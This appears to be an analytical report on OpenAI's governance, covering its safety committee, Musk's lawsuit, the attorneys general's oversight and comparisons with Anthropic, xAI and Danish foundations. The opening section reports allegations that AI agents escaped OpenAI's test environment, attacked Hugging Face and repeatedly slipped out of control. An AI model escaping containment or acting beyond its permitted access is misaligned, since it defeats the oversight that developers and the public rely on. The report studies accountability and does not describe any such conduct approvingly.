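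Bonta argues that OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI removed protections from dangerous models while experimenting with them, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but Bonta's office also complains that OpenAI would not provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had answered subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

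These are allegations, and OpenAI rejects their portrayal of the company. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

OpenAI had also published more than companies usually do after a security failure. In August it released *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a technical report, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation. On the day California sued, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described a pilot in which METR and three other outside groups would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Two days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*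 (2026), OpenAI said it now monitored all internal uses of its models that involve tools and had paused some training and evaluation. It also acknowledged that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

These steps would have been more reassuring before July. They are also mostly voluntary, so OpenAI could scale them back later, but it cannot drop the SSC without breaking its agreement with California.

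### What did the safety committee do?

No public evidence has emerged that the SSC intervened before the attack or ordered anything after it. Kolter testified in May that the committee had earlier made formal requests to delay two releases. He had not commented publicly on the incidents by mid-September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

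The SSC may have acted in private. It could have been responsible for the pause in training, for instance, and its members had good reason to say little during investigations. Christiano's arrival was the clearest public change to the committee.

The SSC's best-known power is to halt a release, but that would have come too late to prevent the attack, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee's oversight and approval rights also cover development. Those rights seem to clearly cover OpenAI's decision to test models without their usual protections in an environment they could escape.

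Nguyen and colleagues object to the phrase "rogue agents" for a related reason. If investigators focus on the models' behavior, they may overlook the people who designed the tests and decided how closely to watch them. A committee can review those decisions in advance.

The SSC's records from the first half of 2026 would help to show what went wrong. If the committee examined the testing environment, thought it safe and approved the tests, it needs better expertise. If it raised concerns and management overrode them, its approval right was not effective, and OpenAI may have broken the conditions. If it never examined the environment and nobody asked for its approval, the undisclosed contract may be too narrow, or the PBC may not have followed it.

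OpenAI released Astra, the model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, in early September, about six weeks after announcing the Hugging Face attack. The SSC either approved the release or chose not to stop it. That decision may have been reasonable, because the safeguards on a public model differ from those in an internal experiment, but the committee's reasons are not public.

### Changes to safety teams

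A part-time committee depends on the company's safety staff for evidence, so changes to those teams matter even though the conditions do not mention them. The report card describes four internal safety groups at OpenAI (Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness) as closing over roughly two years. OpenAI closed the first two in 2024, well before it made any commitments to the attorneys general, so these details do not support the report card's claim that all four have been dissolved since the restructuring.

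The most important case is the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, the month of the attack. OpenAI says the team remains. Both could be partly right if OpenAI moved the same people and duties to another part of the company. The SSC still needs a group with enough authority to carry out the assessments, and it needs to receive the results unfiltered.

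A second dispute concerns the investigation of the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that in October three former employees who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation published a letter responding to allegations about why OpenAI had fired them. OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. A company can have good grounds to dismiss people who work on safety, but the SSC should want to hear from them directly, not only through management.

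### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed paperwork with the SEC for an initial public offering (IPO). It had "not decided on timing yet" and thought some of its plans might be easier to carry out as a private company, according to the Associated Press's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have gone public by early December.

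Going public would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would still hold the Class N shares and appoint every PBC director, and nothing in the memorandum makes those shares expire when the company lists. The nonprofit might also have to approve the offering, since the exceptions to its veto over new voting shares do not cover a sale to the public.

The nonprofit's protection against other shareholders could weaken, though. With its 26 percent stake, it can block a director's removal unless holders of about 90 percent of the other shares vote for it. That threshold would fall to 83 percent if new share issues and the nonprofit's own sales cut its stake to 20 percent, and to 74 percent if they cut it to 10 percent. The yearly limit on removals would still apply.

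The nonprofit also has good reason to want a listing, because it could then sell shares easily. At the June valuation of $852 billion, it could fund the whole $25 billion pledge by selling about a ninth of its stake, ignoring dilution.

Public investors would also add pressure. If the SSC delayed a model, the share price might fall the same day, and thousands of employees with stock would see how much they had lost. In November 2023, employees with a share sale pending helped force the board to reverse itself. Stock exchanges normally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent, but exempt companies in which one owner holds most of the votes for directors. The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's board, so OpenAI could probably claim that exemption, and then the attorneys general's condition would be the main rule requiring an independent majority.

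If OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would have to disclose much more, because the SEC requires public companies to describe their governance and their significant dealings with directors and major shareholders. OpenAI might finally have to explain the nonprofit's warrant, the Safety and Security Committee's contract and the terms on which it buys from companies its directors partly own.

Some critics do not want to wait for that. The Economic Security Project published a coalition's request that Bonta commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the IPO and assess whether OpenAI's governance and its compliance with the 2025 conditions adequately protect those assets. A review would be most useful before the sale, because the nonprofit's share would be much harder to correct once thousands of outside investors had bought stock on the existing terms.

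## Who can enforce the mission in court?

The coalition that wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before an IPO had to ask California's attorney general for one, because its members were unlikely to get it by suing. A court hears a case only from someone with standing, which usually means a personal stake in the outcome. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and a benefit that everyone shares does not normally give a person standing.

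### Who may sue, and what they must show

| Possible enforcer | What it must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Misuse of charitable assets, or a breach of the 2025 conditions | Limited staff, politics and incomplete information |
| The nonprofit's directors | A current seat on the board, and harm to the charity or its assets | Most of them also sit on the PBC's board |
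| Donors | A gift for a specific charitable purpose, a breach of that purpose, and a lawsuit filed in time | Most donations have no written conditions |
| PBC shareholders | Enough shares, and a failure to balance profit against the public benefit | A high ownership threshold and a lenient test for directors |
| Employees | A broken contract or a false promise made to them | A win compensates the employee and may not change OpenAI |
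| The public | The attorney general's permission to sue | No right to sue on its own |

California's nonprofit law lets a charity's directors and officers sue over misuse of its assets. Directors who leave normally lose that right. Musk resigned in 2018, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard his case against OpenAI, held that his standing had to come from an interest in the charity's assets. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley also gave up a director's right to sue when they left the board in November 2023. If they had thought someone was misusing the charity's assets, they would have done better to sue before resigning, because California's Supreme Court had held earlier that year, in *Turner v. Victoria*, that a director who loses the seat after filing a lawsuit can continue it.

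OpenAI argued that this California law did not apply to a charity formed in Delaware. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because OpenAI had its headquarters and charitable assets in California and had allegedly broken its duties there.

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders of the PBC can sue over the duty to balance profit and public benefit only if they together own at least 2 percent of the shares. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. The nonprofit, Microsoft and SoftBank each own enough. Greg Brockman appears to as well, since his stake was worth about $30 billion. Ordinary employees would have to sue together in very large numbers to reach 2 percent.

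The threshold falls sharply if a PBC lists its shares on a national stock exchange, because shareholders then need only 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. After an IPO, an advocacy group with a few wealthy supporters could therefore meet the threshold, though plaintiffs suing on the company's behalf generally must have owned their shares when the directors made the disputed decision.

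A lawsuit would still be hard to win. Delaware law upholds the directors' decision about how to balance the mission against profits if they were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Investors could also use the same right to sue to argue that the directors had favored the mission too much over profits.

To sue, employees need a claim of their own. Someone who took a lower salary because OpenAI promised to remain a nonprofit might sue for fraud. In California, that employee would have to prove that the promise was false, that whoever made it knew it was false and intended people to rely on it, and that the employee reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. An employee who won would usually receive money. Members of the public can petition the attorney general, as the San Francisco Foundation and others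 did in 2025, or ask for permission to sue in the attorney general's name.

### When a gift creates a trust

A donor has a stronger claim if the gift created a charitable trust, which is property that someone must use for a particular charitable purpose. A trust requires a donor who intended to create it, identifiable property, and a charitable purpose. For example, money given to a hospital for medical research can create a trust, while money given for the hospital's general purposes is an ordinary gift.

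Until 1964 only California's attorney general could enforce such a trust. That year the state's Supreme Court also allowed people with a "special interest" in a trust to sue, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one office. In a 2005 case, a court let a donor sue UCLA over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had paid for and claimed the university had not filled with anyone qualified. The Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that California courts often follow, excluded donors from the people who can sue in its 1959 version but includes them in its 2012 version.

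OpenAI (2025) asked Gonzalez Rogers to rule without a trial that Musk had no standing and no trust to enforce. It argued in part that Musk had not given his money to OpenAI directly. He had given most of it to donor-advised funds, whose sponsors legally own the money but usually follow the donor's advice about where to send it. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the sponsors had sent the money to OpenAI on his advice, and that denying him standing would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Her ruling does not bind other judges, but another donor who gave through such a fund could cite it.

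### What Musk had to prove

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case and sued again in federal court on August 5. In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to halt OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She wrote that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up," according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune (2025) reported that she strongly indicated she would be inclined to block the conversion if there was a trust.

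Musk had also accused OpenAI of fraud but dropped those claims on April 25, 2026, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Dropping them was surprising in one respect, because the best-known evidence in the case bears most directly on fraud. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private notes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt." Without the fraud claims, Musk no longer had to prove that anyone had meant to deceive him or that he had reasonably believed them.

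Two claims remained against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and OpenAI to dismantle the for-profit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The nonprofit was therefore both a defendant and the charity that would have received the money.

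Musk said he gave his $38 million on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes the 2015 messages his lawyers relied on. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." He added that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman told Musk that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit.

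OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk's donations had come without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce." The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent the money years earlier.

The 2015 messages show that Musk cared how OpenAI would be run, but they do not clearly make his gifts conditional on it. His September 2017 email, in which he refused to give more unless the others committed to a nonprofit, reads much more like a condition, but he had already given most of the money by then. After leaving the board in 2018, he paid just under $10 million more, for OpenAI's offices. A court could have decided that the 2017 condition covered only the later payments, leaving him with a much smaller trust to enforce.

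Musk's testimony about the caps created another difficulty. He had said earlier that a for-profit with capped returns would not break the promise, but he told OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, that it depended on how high the cap was, Fortune reported. A limit on the cap is hard to prove as a condition of a gift, since Musk and OpenAI had never agreed on a number. He also testified that he had read only the headline of the term sheet Altman sent him, not the "fine print," according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*.

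The same answer could have helped Musk on timing. If the promise was broken only once the caps were too high, he could say he couldn't have known about the breach until he learned how high they were. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), his position was that Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps. But that contract set a new cap, and OpenAI removed the caps only in October 2025, more than a year after Musk filed the federal case.

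Gonzalez Rogers kept most discussion of AI's dangers out of the trial and told the lawyers that it was not about whether AI had harmed humanity. Even if the jurors had reached Musk's main claim, they would have decided what a donor and a charity had agreed to, not whether OpenAI's work was benefiting everyone.

### The verdict and the appeal

The limitation period, or deadline for filing a lawsuit, was three years for Musk's claim of breach of charitable trust and two years for his claim of unjust enrichment. Under the discovery rule, the period starts when the person suing learns, or should have learned, the facts behind the claim, which may be after the breach. Musk therefore needed to show that he had no good reason to discover the breach of trust before August 5, 2021, or the unjust enrichment before August 5, 2022. The American Bazaar gives November 14, 2021, as the cut-off for the claim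 against Microsoft.

Musk said he had come to distrust his co-founders "by degrees." He described three phases, the last beginning around 2022 (The Ringer, 2026). But he had testified before the trial that in 2017 he began to suspect he was being "swindled." In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft," and he told the jury that he had stopped paying OpenAI's rent that year because he no longer trusted Altman. These statements made it hard for him to argue that he had no reason to investigate until after August 2021.

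On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims were filed too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge made the final decision. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's findings as the court's own, Gold and Delouya reported, and dismissed the claims from the bench. The claim against Microsoft also failed, because it depended on the breach of trust, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*.

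Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, or whether OpenAI had breached it. OpenAI also argued that Musk didn't deserve a remedy because he had acted badly himself by trying to hire its employees for a rival business, but the jurors never considered that argument.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality." Savitt told reporters that it was "a substantive one," because Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. The deadline matters because witnesses forget and companies need to know when they can rely on their own structure. Savitt also said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts," and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. But the jury made no finding on whether OpenAI was faithful to its mission.

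Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. Goldman reports that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult, because when Musk should have known about the breach is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. He would have a better chance if he could show a legal error, for instance in the judge's instructions to the jury on when the limitations period starts. Even if he won the appeal, the case would probably go back to the trial court, where he would still have to prove that a trust existed.

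The judge had also left other parts of the lawsuit for a second phase, including antitrust claims by Musk's side and OpenAI's counterclaims over his attempts to disrupt its business. Neither would settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors.

### Promises that erode in small steps

OpenAI moved away from its original structure over about eight years, and Musk's deadline for filing the trust claim depended on which step should have made him aware of it.

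| Event | Date | Deadline if the three years start here |
|---|---|---|
| Musk suspects he is being "swindled" | 2017 | 2020 |
| OpenAI announces OpenAI LP | March 2019 | March 2022 |
| Musk writes that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI | September 2020 | September 2023 |
| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | January 2023 | January 2026 |
| OpenAI removes the caps | October 2025 | October 2028 |

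Musk's federal case of August 2024 was on time only if the limitations period began with Microsoft's 2023 investment or shortly before it. The state case he filed six months earlier would also have missed the first three deadlines.

A lawsuit in 2019 would have been on time but weak. OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the business, that investors' returns were limited and that everyone involved had agreed that the mission came first. Microsoft had not yet invested when OpenAI announced the capped-profit partnership. There was also no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the caps were, or that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the business. A donor could see how much the charity had given up only several years after the announcement that made it possible.

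The deadline for suing gives an organization a reason to change slowly, whether or not it means to exploit the deadline. Each step looks minor and keeps some of the original promise. Donors who object early seem unreasonable, but if they wait for clear proof, they may lose the right to sue. The discovery rule is supposed to prevent this, but it protects people who had no warning better than people who were uneasy and let themselves be reassured. Altman wrote to Musk in March 2019 that investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit." Musk's lawyers treated such messages as reassurance that had delayed him, but the messages also disclosed that OpenAI now had investors.

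Other donors may still be able to sue in time despite the verdict. Musk had been co-chair of OpenAI, received its plans in advance and complained about it in public. A court might set a later deadline for a donor who had none of that information, although the 2019 announcement was public. Someone with standing might also argue that OpenAI's removal of the caps in October 2025 was a new breach with its own deadline. OpenAI would probably answer that the removal continued a change that began in 2019, and that the nonprofit had received fair value for what it gave up.

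Donors can reduce the danger by putting conditions in writing at the start, with a figure for anything that can vary, such as a return cap. If they later become uneasy but do not want to sue, they can ask for a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the deadline for suing while the two sides talk.

### What the attorneys general can do

The attorneys general do not need to have donated to OpenAI to enforce its mission, because their job, as Piedmont Exedra explains, is to make sure that charitable assets serve charitable purposes. They can demand documents, sue the charity or its directors, and ask a court to stop or undo a transaction.

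California's attorney general also has far more time than Musk did, because state law allows ten years for a lawsuit to enforce a charitable trust. If that period began when OpenAI moved the nonprofit's assets and employees into the for-profit in 2019, it would not end until 2029. A judge might still hesitate to undo transactions that old, especially once the public owned shares in the business, but could order a less drastic remedy, such as a payment to the nonprofit.

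In 2025 the two offices used the threat of a lawsuit to win concessions that no donor had obtained, including continued nonprofit control and a rule that safety and security decisions must be based only on the mission. They did not have to prove in court that a trust existed.

California also protected itself in case OpenAI's account was wrong. Its memorandum with OpenAI reserves the attorney general's rights and records that he relied on the company's statements. If an important statement turned out to be false, he could argue that his reason for not opposing the restructuring no longer held. California recorded its reliance at the time, whereas Musk had to reconstruct his from old emails and memory. The protection is limited, because a statement can be true when OpenAI makes it and become false later. For changes after October 2025, California depends more on the specific conditions and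 on OpenAI giving notice when required.

The attorneys general also decide which cases are worth bringing. In April 2025, California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit. He had good reason to avoid siding with a plaintiff who ran a competitor and had just tried to buy the charity's assets. But if the state had brought its own claim for breach of trust, the defendants could not have defeated it by challenging Musk's standing or citing his three-year deadline.

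Politics affects that choice because voters elect both attorneys general. A successor may care less about OpenAI or want to be seen attacking it. OpenAI is also a large employer in California, and even without the reported talk in 2025 of the company leaving, an elected official would have known that the state might lose jobs.

Limited staffing also constrains the two offices, which supervise many thousands of charities. Aprill and colleagues had pointed to regulators' depleted budgets before the restructuring. California can charge the nonprofit for experts when it reviews certain proposed changes. That helps with reviewing a single large transaction, but less with monitoring a business that may make important decisions every week.

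The attorneys general also depend on OpenAI for much of their information. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack showed that the state was willing to take OpenAI to court but was struggling to get answers from the company. The state may also keep what it learns confidential.

Musk's lawsuit was more useful to the public in this respect, even though he lost. His lawyers could demand internal documents, and many became exhibits that anyone could read. The case made public the terms of Microsoft's caps, Brockman's notes and the total that the business had to pay others before the nonprofit's main claim began. It also made public a March 2018 email about Altman's plans for a commercial venture, in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans."

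## Have similar commitments lasted at other companies, and why?

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it had started as a charity. Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind did not start as charities, so they had no charitable assets for a state to protect. None of the three capped its investors' returns. Anthropic's and xAI's commitments, and DeepMind's hopes, concerned each company's purpose and who would control it.

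| Company | What it promised or sought | Legal form | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trustees with no financial stake would choose most directors | A PBC with a special share for a trust | Large majorities of stockholders at first; now, on one reading, founders and employees together | Still in place, beside a founders' share with 50.1 percent of most votes |
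| xAI | A "material positive impact on society and the environment" | Nevada benefit corporation | Its owners | Ended in May 2024, a little over a year after xAI's founding |
| Google DeepMind | Independence from its parent company | None; its leaders were still negotiating | Google | Google ended the talks in 2021 |

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's structure is the closest to OpenAI's present one. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity." The earliest version, from 2021, referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026). Both versions are too broad to settle many disputes, so the change probably made little practical difference.

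Shareholders normally choose a public benefit corporation's directors. Anthropic tried to correct this weakness in 2023 by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustee seats. The trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect directors but pays it nothing. When former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke became a trustee in June 2026, Anthropic stressed that trustees own none of its stock and take no share of its profits.

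Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect a majority of the company's board within four years. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Each step depended on time passing or on how much money Anthropic had raised.

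A large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, though the required majority would grow as the trust gained board seats. The trust's designers called this "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, also drew attention to who could enforce the trust agreement. The designers had named the company and groups of stockholders who had owned enough stock for long enough, but not the public.

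Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, see the stockholders' power as a strength. Gioino (2026) describes that power as a "kill switch" in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fried told her that trustees who know investors can throw them out will push the company in a certain direction but back off before going too far. This is a good argument if the main danger is reckless trustees, but a poor one if the main danger is a profitable product that the trustees rightly want to stop, because investors would then have the strongest reason to use that power.

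For three years the public could not check how the switch worked. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust. Any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Later that month Anthropic included the agreement as an exhibit to its stock market filing, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

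The trust also lost its working majority through a single vacancy, without any change to the governing documents. It had the right to elect four of seven directors, but one of its four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and by October the trust had not replaced him. That left its appointees with three of the six filled seats, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. No public evidence suggests that this affected the outcome of a vote.

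### The founders' share

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give its seven co-founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company went public in November, describes the result. A company owned by the founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Preferred shareholders previously elected one director, but now the trust and the founders choose the whole board between them.

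The voting power of Anthropic's seven founders is far larger than their financial stake. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5 percent of the company. Together, the founders therefore own roughly 10 percent. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. If they all do, they will own about 2 percent of Anthropic and still cast 50.1 percent of the votes.

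Issuing new shares does not reduce that percentage. The Class F share disappears only when fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. The trust's own share has no end date.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from a kind of pressure that helped to end OpenAI's caps. Investors can refuse to buy the stock, but they cannot outvote the founders. The arrangement does less to protect the trust from the founders. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees special stock with tie-breaking votes on some issues. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule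 the trust. If he is right, that power, which Fried and Reiter attributed to investors in June, had passed largely to insiders by the time Anthropic listed.

Founders and employees may well care more about the mission than a pension fund does. But they also make the decisions that the trust's directors are supposed to oversee, and many of them own a lot of stock. Rijo reports that employees lose their special stock if they go to work for a competitor, so someone who joins a rival in protest also gives up the vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It acts mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

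Anthropic has so far kept its main promise, because the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board. But there is no known case of the trust's directors stopping the founders from doing something profitable. Fried thought it would take 10 or 15 years of success before another company might copy the structure.

### xAI and Google DeepMind

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required the company to publish an annual report on its effect on society. xAI does not seem to have published one.

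In May 2024 xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) without announcing it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites state records that CNBC had reported on. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI over its mission. A year later one of his lawyers still described xAI in court as a PBC, and Fortune listed it as one in an article about OpenAI's restructuring. Customers and recruits could easily have kept relying on a commitment that no longer existed.

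xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month, so investors may have preferred an ordinary corporation. But no evidence has emerged that they asked for one, and the public benefit duty had cost them very little. Musk's own wishes are a simpler explanation. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, his rocket company, which went public that June with shares that give him extra votes. Even if xAI had kept its purpose clause, the people who decide how much to spend on AI, and why, would now answer to SpaceX's shareholders.

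DeepMind's founders sold the London laboratory to Google in 2014, and Google paid for its large losses. The founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy, arguing that no single company should control the powerful AI they were working on. Singh (2021), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Google called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

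Google could do this without breaking a contract, because the two sides had never agreed on an independent structure. The founders' best chance to insist on one was before the sale, when they could have refused Google's offer, because afterward they could only ask for it or resign.

### Companies that foundations control

Nonprofits have controlled some businesses for more than a century. Most of the evidence comes from Denmark, where founders of successful companies often gave them to industrial foundations. An industrial foundation has no owners, controls a business and usually gives money to science or other causes. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left his brewery to it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose origins go back to the insulin makers of the 1920s, has about 28 percent of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but 77 percent of the votes.

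*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with those that had other kinds of owners. Foundations were much less likely than other owners to give up ownership, and their companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite this research as showing that about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of others.

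The gap is large, but foundation ownership may not have caused all of it. Founders tend to give foundations businesses that are already mature and profitable, which would probably outlive the average company under any owner. A company can also survive for 40 years while neglecting its founder's wishes. So the finding that foundations rarely give up ownership is better evidence about whether control lasts than the survival figures.

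Such control can adapt when a company needs money, as it did at Carlsberg. Carlsberg's foundation once had to own at least 51 percent of the company. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter to allow it to hold as little as 25 percent of the capital, as long as it kept 51 percent of the votes. The following year Carlsberg raised money from shareholders to help pay for its part in taking over the brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation gave up a larger share of future profits but kept control, much as OpenAI's nonprofit did in 2025.

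Novo Nordisk is a more direct comparison with OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. In October 2025 the foundation wanted to change more of the company's board than the board would accept. The foundation got its way when the chairman, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors agreed to leave. The next month, shareholders elected the foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board.

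The Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted faster commercial change after the company lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs. It was not asking Novo Nordisk to sacrifice profit, so other shareholders had no obvious reason to resist. Novo Nordisk's value also lay in factories, patents and approved medicines, which the company would keep even if many employees suddenly resigned.

Danish foundations differ from an AI start-up in other ways too:

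- They usually received a profitable business, whereas OpenAI had to find investors before it had much to sell.
- Their companies can pay for most of their growth out of earnings.
- Their purposes seldom require them to hold back a profitable product. A foundation that supports science with beer dividends generally wants to sell more beer.
- The founder gives up the assets for good, and the foundation's board needs the approval of Danish authorities to change its charter.

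This form is rare in the United States because tax law generally stops a private foundation from owning more than 20 percent of a business. The best-known exception is the chocolate maker Hershey, which is controlled by a charitable trust for a children's school. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company. Workers and townspeople objected, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who had legal authority over the trust, held the trustees back by persuading a court to block the sale temporarily. The trustees then turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion.

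### Capital and competition

The most common explanation for weakening commitments is that a company needs money from people who do not share them. Lévesque (2026) compares Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The three companies have different legal structures, but Lévesque finds that they "ultimately converge towards for-profit goals" because advanced AI costs so much to build and run.

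Anthropic's contracts show how this can happen even when investors have few votes. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $33.2 billion and it lost $1.26 billion on its operations. Some of the companies that sell it computing power also lend it money and buy its shares. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, though Anthropic blacked out the targets. If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for six months and the company missed a target, the delay could cost it funding whether or not Google had a seat on the board.

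Anthropic has raised about $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, and its investors have not made it abolish its trust. But OpenAI's investors successfully pressed it to end its caps on returns. This may be because a cap costs investors a definite amount of money if the company does well enough, whereas a trust that chooses directors may never cost them anything, and they can tell themselves that it won't. This would also explain why OpenAI's investors accepted nonprofit control in 2025 once the caps were being removed.

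The need for capital does not explain very well why xAI dropped its public benefit status within about 14 months. The status put no limit on returns and seems to have imposed few duties that anyone enforced.

Lévesque's conclusion is also hard to test with three companies in the same industry. They all face the same rivals and the same chip prices, so they might behave alike even if their structures had some effect. Better evidence would come from comparing similar decisions made under similar financial pressure, such as whether to release a model with a particular dangerous capability. Lévesque writes that the companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest," which is too strong. OpenAI's safety committee formally asked the company to delay two releases, and the company has not suggested that the delays were good for business. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that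 no structure is yet known to have made one of these companies give up something its competitors were determined to build.

Anthropic's plans fit that version. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company will unilaterally accept evaluators inside its offices, but will slow the development of advanced AI only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also told investors that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. A trust can replace directors who believe this, but the new directors would face the same competition.

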